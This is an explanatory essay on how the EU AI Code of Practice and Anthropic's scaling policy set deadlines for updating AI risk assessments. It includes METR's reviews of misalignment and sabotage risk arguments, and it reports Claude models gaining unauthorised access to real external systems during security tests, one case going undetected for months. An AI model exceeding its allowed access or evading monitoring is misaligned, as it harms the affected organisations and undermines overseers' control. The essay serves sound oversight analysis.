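The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to meet these duties. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the Code's rules on the most serious risks and assumes that they will apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

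A company that signs the Code divides each main risk into tiers, mostly according to what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and they must include at least one that the current model has not reached. Under Measure 1.1, the company estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. These estimates are arrival forecasts like those of the AI Futures Project, but for the company's own products. They also suggest when the present assessment will stop being useful, since tests of a tier 2 model are weak evidence about a tier 3 model.

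Measure 4.1 of the Code requires a safety margin. For example, if a risk becomes unacceptable once a model succeeds at half of a set of simulated attacks, the company must act at a success rate below half. The margin must allow for capability gains after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do, and people getting around safeguards. The company must also consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past, which gives it a reason to track their accuracy. The Code doesn't set the size of the margin, so each company chooses and justifies its own.

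Measure 7.2 comes closest to setting an expiry date for a risk assessment. Before releasing a model, the company normally sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The report explains why the risk is acceptable and must describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. Unlike the tiers, these conditions do not have to be measurable. A company could therefore write "an unusually large increase in computing power" without giving a number, as METR did in 2025, and nobody could tell exactly when the condition had been met.

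Measure 7.6 covers updates. The company must revise its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its explanation. Examples include one of the listed conditions coming true, a material change in the model's abilities or uses, a serious incident or near miss, and new evidence that the original tests were misleading. For its most capable models on the market, the company must also send an update at least every six months, unless one of these exceptions applies:

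- The model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report.
- The company will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe as, or safer than, a suitable reference model for every identified risk.

### One model's year under the Code

Suppose a company releases a model called Heron on 1 February. According to Heron's Model Report, the justification for accepting the risk no longer holds if Heron succeeds at more than 40% of simulated attacks on computer networks.

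| Date | Event | What the Code requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | The company releases Heron, which succeeds at 20% of the attacks | A full assessment and a Model Report |
| 15 April | The company lets Heron run its own code, which raises its success rate to 31% | A new assessment and an updated report before customers get the change |
| 10 June | Outside researchers publish a method that raises the rate to 43% | Nothing until the company finds out |
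| 24 June | The company learns of the method | An update within a "reasonable amount of time" |
| 5 August | The company adds safeguards and completes the update | Access for the AI Office within five business days |
| 1 February | A year has passed since the release | A review of the company's whole safety framework, looking 12 months ahead |
| 5 February | Six months have passed since the last update | Another update, unless an exception applies |

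Heron's report was out of date for eight weeks, from 10 June to 5 August. The company did not know this for the first two weeks, and the length of the other six depended on what counts as a reasonable time to update it. If criminals had found the method and kept it secret, the next compulsory update would have been due on 15 October, six months after the April one. That update would have helped only if the company's testers had also discovered the method.

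The rules are much stricter about changes the company makes itself. In April it had to finish the assessment before customers got the new tool, so there was no gap.

The exceptions can let a report stand for longer. If the company plans to release Heron 2 on 25 February, it can skip the update due on 5 February. That exception relies on a forecast of the release date, and Measure 7.6 has no rule for a launch delayed until May. The exception for unchanged models is sensible when considering the model alone, but risk also depends on what other people know. An unchanged model can become riskier when someone publishes a way around its safeguards, and then only the event-based rules require an update.

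### Forecasts that companies make together

Measure 1.1 allows a company to draw on surveys and combined forecasts that it produces with other companies. A joint forecast could answer a question that separate ones cannot. Suppose five companies each see a 20% chance of reaching a dangerous tier by the end of the year. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them gets there is:

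1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

If all five depend on the same breakthrough, the chance of at least one such model is only 20%. A regulator preparing for the first one needs to know which number is closer to the truth, and cannot work that out from five separate estimates of 20%.

Combining forecasts also tends to cancel out individual errors, as it did when the COVID-19 Forecast Hub combined predictions of deaths. But the Hub's teams could see one another's forecasts and learn the results within weeks, whereas AI companies keep their best evidence secret. A late date suits these companies because it makes costly safeguards seem less urgent.

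Taking the median, as the Hub does, could also hide the most important forecast. If five companies expect to reach the tier in 6, 18, 20, 22 and 24 months, the median is 20 months. The 6-month forecast may come from a company that has already trained the next system, whereas an outlier among epidemic forecasts often comes from a bad model. A joint forecast should therefore show the earliest date as well as the median.

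### How Anthropic's reporting cycle has changed

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, in September 2023. The first version required it to evaluate its models every three months. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that it once finished an evaluation three days late because its staff were improving the tests. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

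The first version also included a sixfold "scaling buffer", meant to leave room for models to grow before they became dangerous. Anthropic found that its methods could not predict such a buffer with confidence and relied on rough estimates instead.

A buffer of this kind lasts for a period that depends on the pace of progress:

months covered = 12 × log(buffer) ÷ log(growth per year)

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which normal progress means that computing power and efficiency each grow threefold a year, for ninefold growth overall. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months, so an evaluation every six months comes before it runs out. If progress is twice as fast, growth is 81-fold a year and the buffer lasts only about five months, so the evaluation comes about a month too late even though the company has kept to its schedule.

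Such a doubling may already have happened, judging by METR's November 2026 estimate of Anthropic's pace.

The consequences of a bad assessment have changed too. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. In February 2026 it replaced this approach with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite that introduced regular Risk Reports. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if one company paused while less careful ones carried on. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The main result of an assessment expiring is therefore a new report and a new decision by the company's leaders.

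Anthropic revised the rewritten policy four times by July 2026. In May, for example, version 3.3 refined the rules for reporting on individual models between the regular reports. Version 3.4, in force from 8 July, has these deadlines:

| Situation | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Regular Risk Report | Every three to six months |
| "Coverage date", the day whose models the report describes | No more than 30 days before publication |
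| Public release of a model significantly more capable than those already analysed | A separate analysis at release |
| Internal model with significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those already analysed | A separate analysis within 30 days of Anthropic's determination |
| Lasting change to the safeguards described in a report | Generally the next Risk Report |

Just before its replacement appears, a Risk Report can describe Anthropic's models as they were about seven months earlier, because reports are six months apart and the coverage date can be up to 30 days before publication. The separate analyses are meant to fill that gap. They also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. The Code's six-month rule does not apply to those models because it covers models on the market.

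But the 30 days for an internal model begin only when Anthropic itself determines that the model poses significantly greater risks. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI similarly criticises the Risk Reports for still relying largely on self-reporting, though it welcomes them as a gain in transparency. The public may also not learn of a change in safeguards for months.

### Why METR's agreement with Anthropic may not last

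Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a coverage date of 15 July. Anthropic's most capable model on that date was Model 2, an internal model slightly stronger overall than Claude Mythos 5. The company concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Its argument included the claims that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent the worst outcomes.

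Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

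The reason for agreement matters because abilities grow. As a simplified illustration, suppose that:

risk = chance the model attempts sabotage × chance it is able to succeed × chance the safeguards fail

With invented values of 5%, 1% for the model's ability and 50% for the safeguards' failure rate, the risk is 0.025%. If the next model's ability rises to 40% and nothing else changes, the risk rises fortyfold to 1%. The company would have to reduce the safeguards' failure rate from 50% to 1.25% to return the risk to 0.025%. Someone who had accepted the first 0.025% estimate because the model's ability was only 1% would have no reason to accept the second.

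An argument based on safeguards can also fail, since a more capable model may be better at evading them. But a company can strengthen its safeguards as its models improve, whereas it cannot keep relying on the models' weak abilities while working to increase them. In its policy, Anthropic accepts that an early case for safety may rely heavily on limited abilities, and expects later ones to include restrictions, monitoring and evidence about how models tend to behave.

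In *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, the researcher Buck Shlegeris predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". The article gives the example of Lab-Bench, a set of biology tests released in July 2024. By September, an OpenAI model scored 75% at correcting errors in laboratory instructions, close to the human experts' score of about 79%. A company that had used low scores on that test to argue that its model was safe would have lost that argument within about two months.

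Months of experience with an unchanged model can strengthen an old conclusion about its risk, but they do not extend that conclusion to a stronger model. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR considered the evidence in Anthropic's earlier Risk Report, from February 2026, inadequate. It still agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It based this conclusion partly on evidence from after the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

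The October review had other limitations. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The review came out on 20 October, 14 weeks after the coverage date. If task time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, as The Information reported, the best models' horizons would have grown by about 85% in those 14 weeks.

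### Dates that come too late and events that nobody notices

A fixed date works even if nobody notices that anything has changed, and outsiders can easily check whether a company has met it. Anthropic could say that its evaluation was three days late, which would be impossible if the deadline depended on a phrase like "significantly more capable". But a fixed date takes no account of how fast models are improving. Shortening the interval helps only up to a point. On a three-month cycle, Anthropic would have had to examine its models again by 15 October, before METR had published its review of the July findings.

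Triggering events can follow the pace of progress, but people may disagree about whether one has occurred. In a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after the coverage date.

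It is hard to tell when a model has crossed such a threshold. One of version 3.4's tests for automated AI research is whether the pace of progress has doubled, with automation plausibly a major cause and even faster progress likely to follow. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". A threshold based on a year's progress may also take months to confirm unless the company acts on a forecast. Anthropic had activated part of its policy by 19 November, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Swedish by Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). If it was responding to the same threshold, it did so about four months after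 the models may have crossed it.

Even a clear-cut event can go unnoticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them on 30 July. In August, staff preparing material for METR came across transcripts that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

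The January case went undiscovered for longer than a six-month reporting cycle. Anthropic's February report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 could not take the case into account because nobody at the company knew about it. A fixed reporting date would not have solved this, because a report published on time still leaves out what the company doesn't know. Preparing records for an outside reviewer brought the case to light.

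The EU Code counts its deadlines for reporting incidents from when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days, so a company that discovers a January breach in August can report it seven months after it happened and still meet the deadline. The Code tries to reduce such delays by requiring companies to monitor models after release and, in most cases, to give independent evaluators free access to them.

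Airport forecasters warn pilots to expect no amendments when observations stop. An AI company could similarly warn readers of its risk assessments by listing the models and uses it does not monitor. Readers would then know that, for these models and uses, a triggering event is unlikely to end the assessment early, and that they should rely on its expiry date instead.
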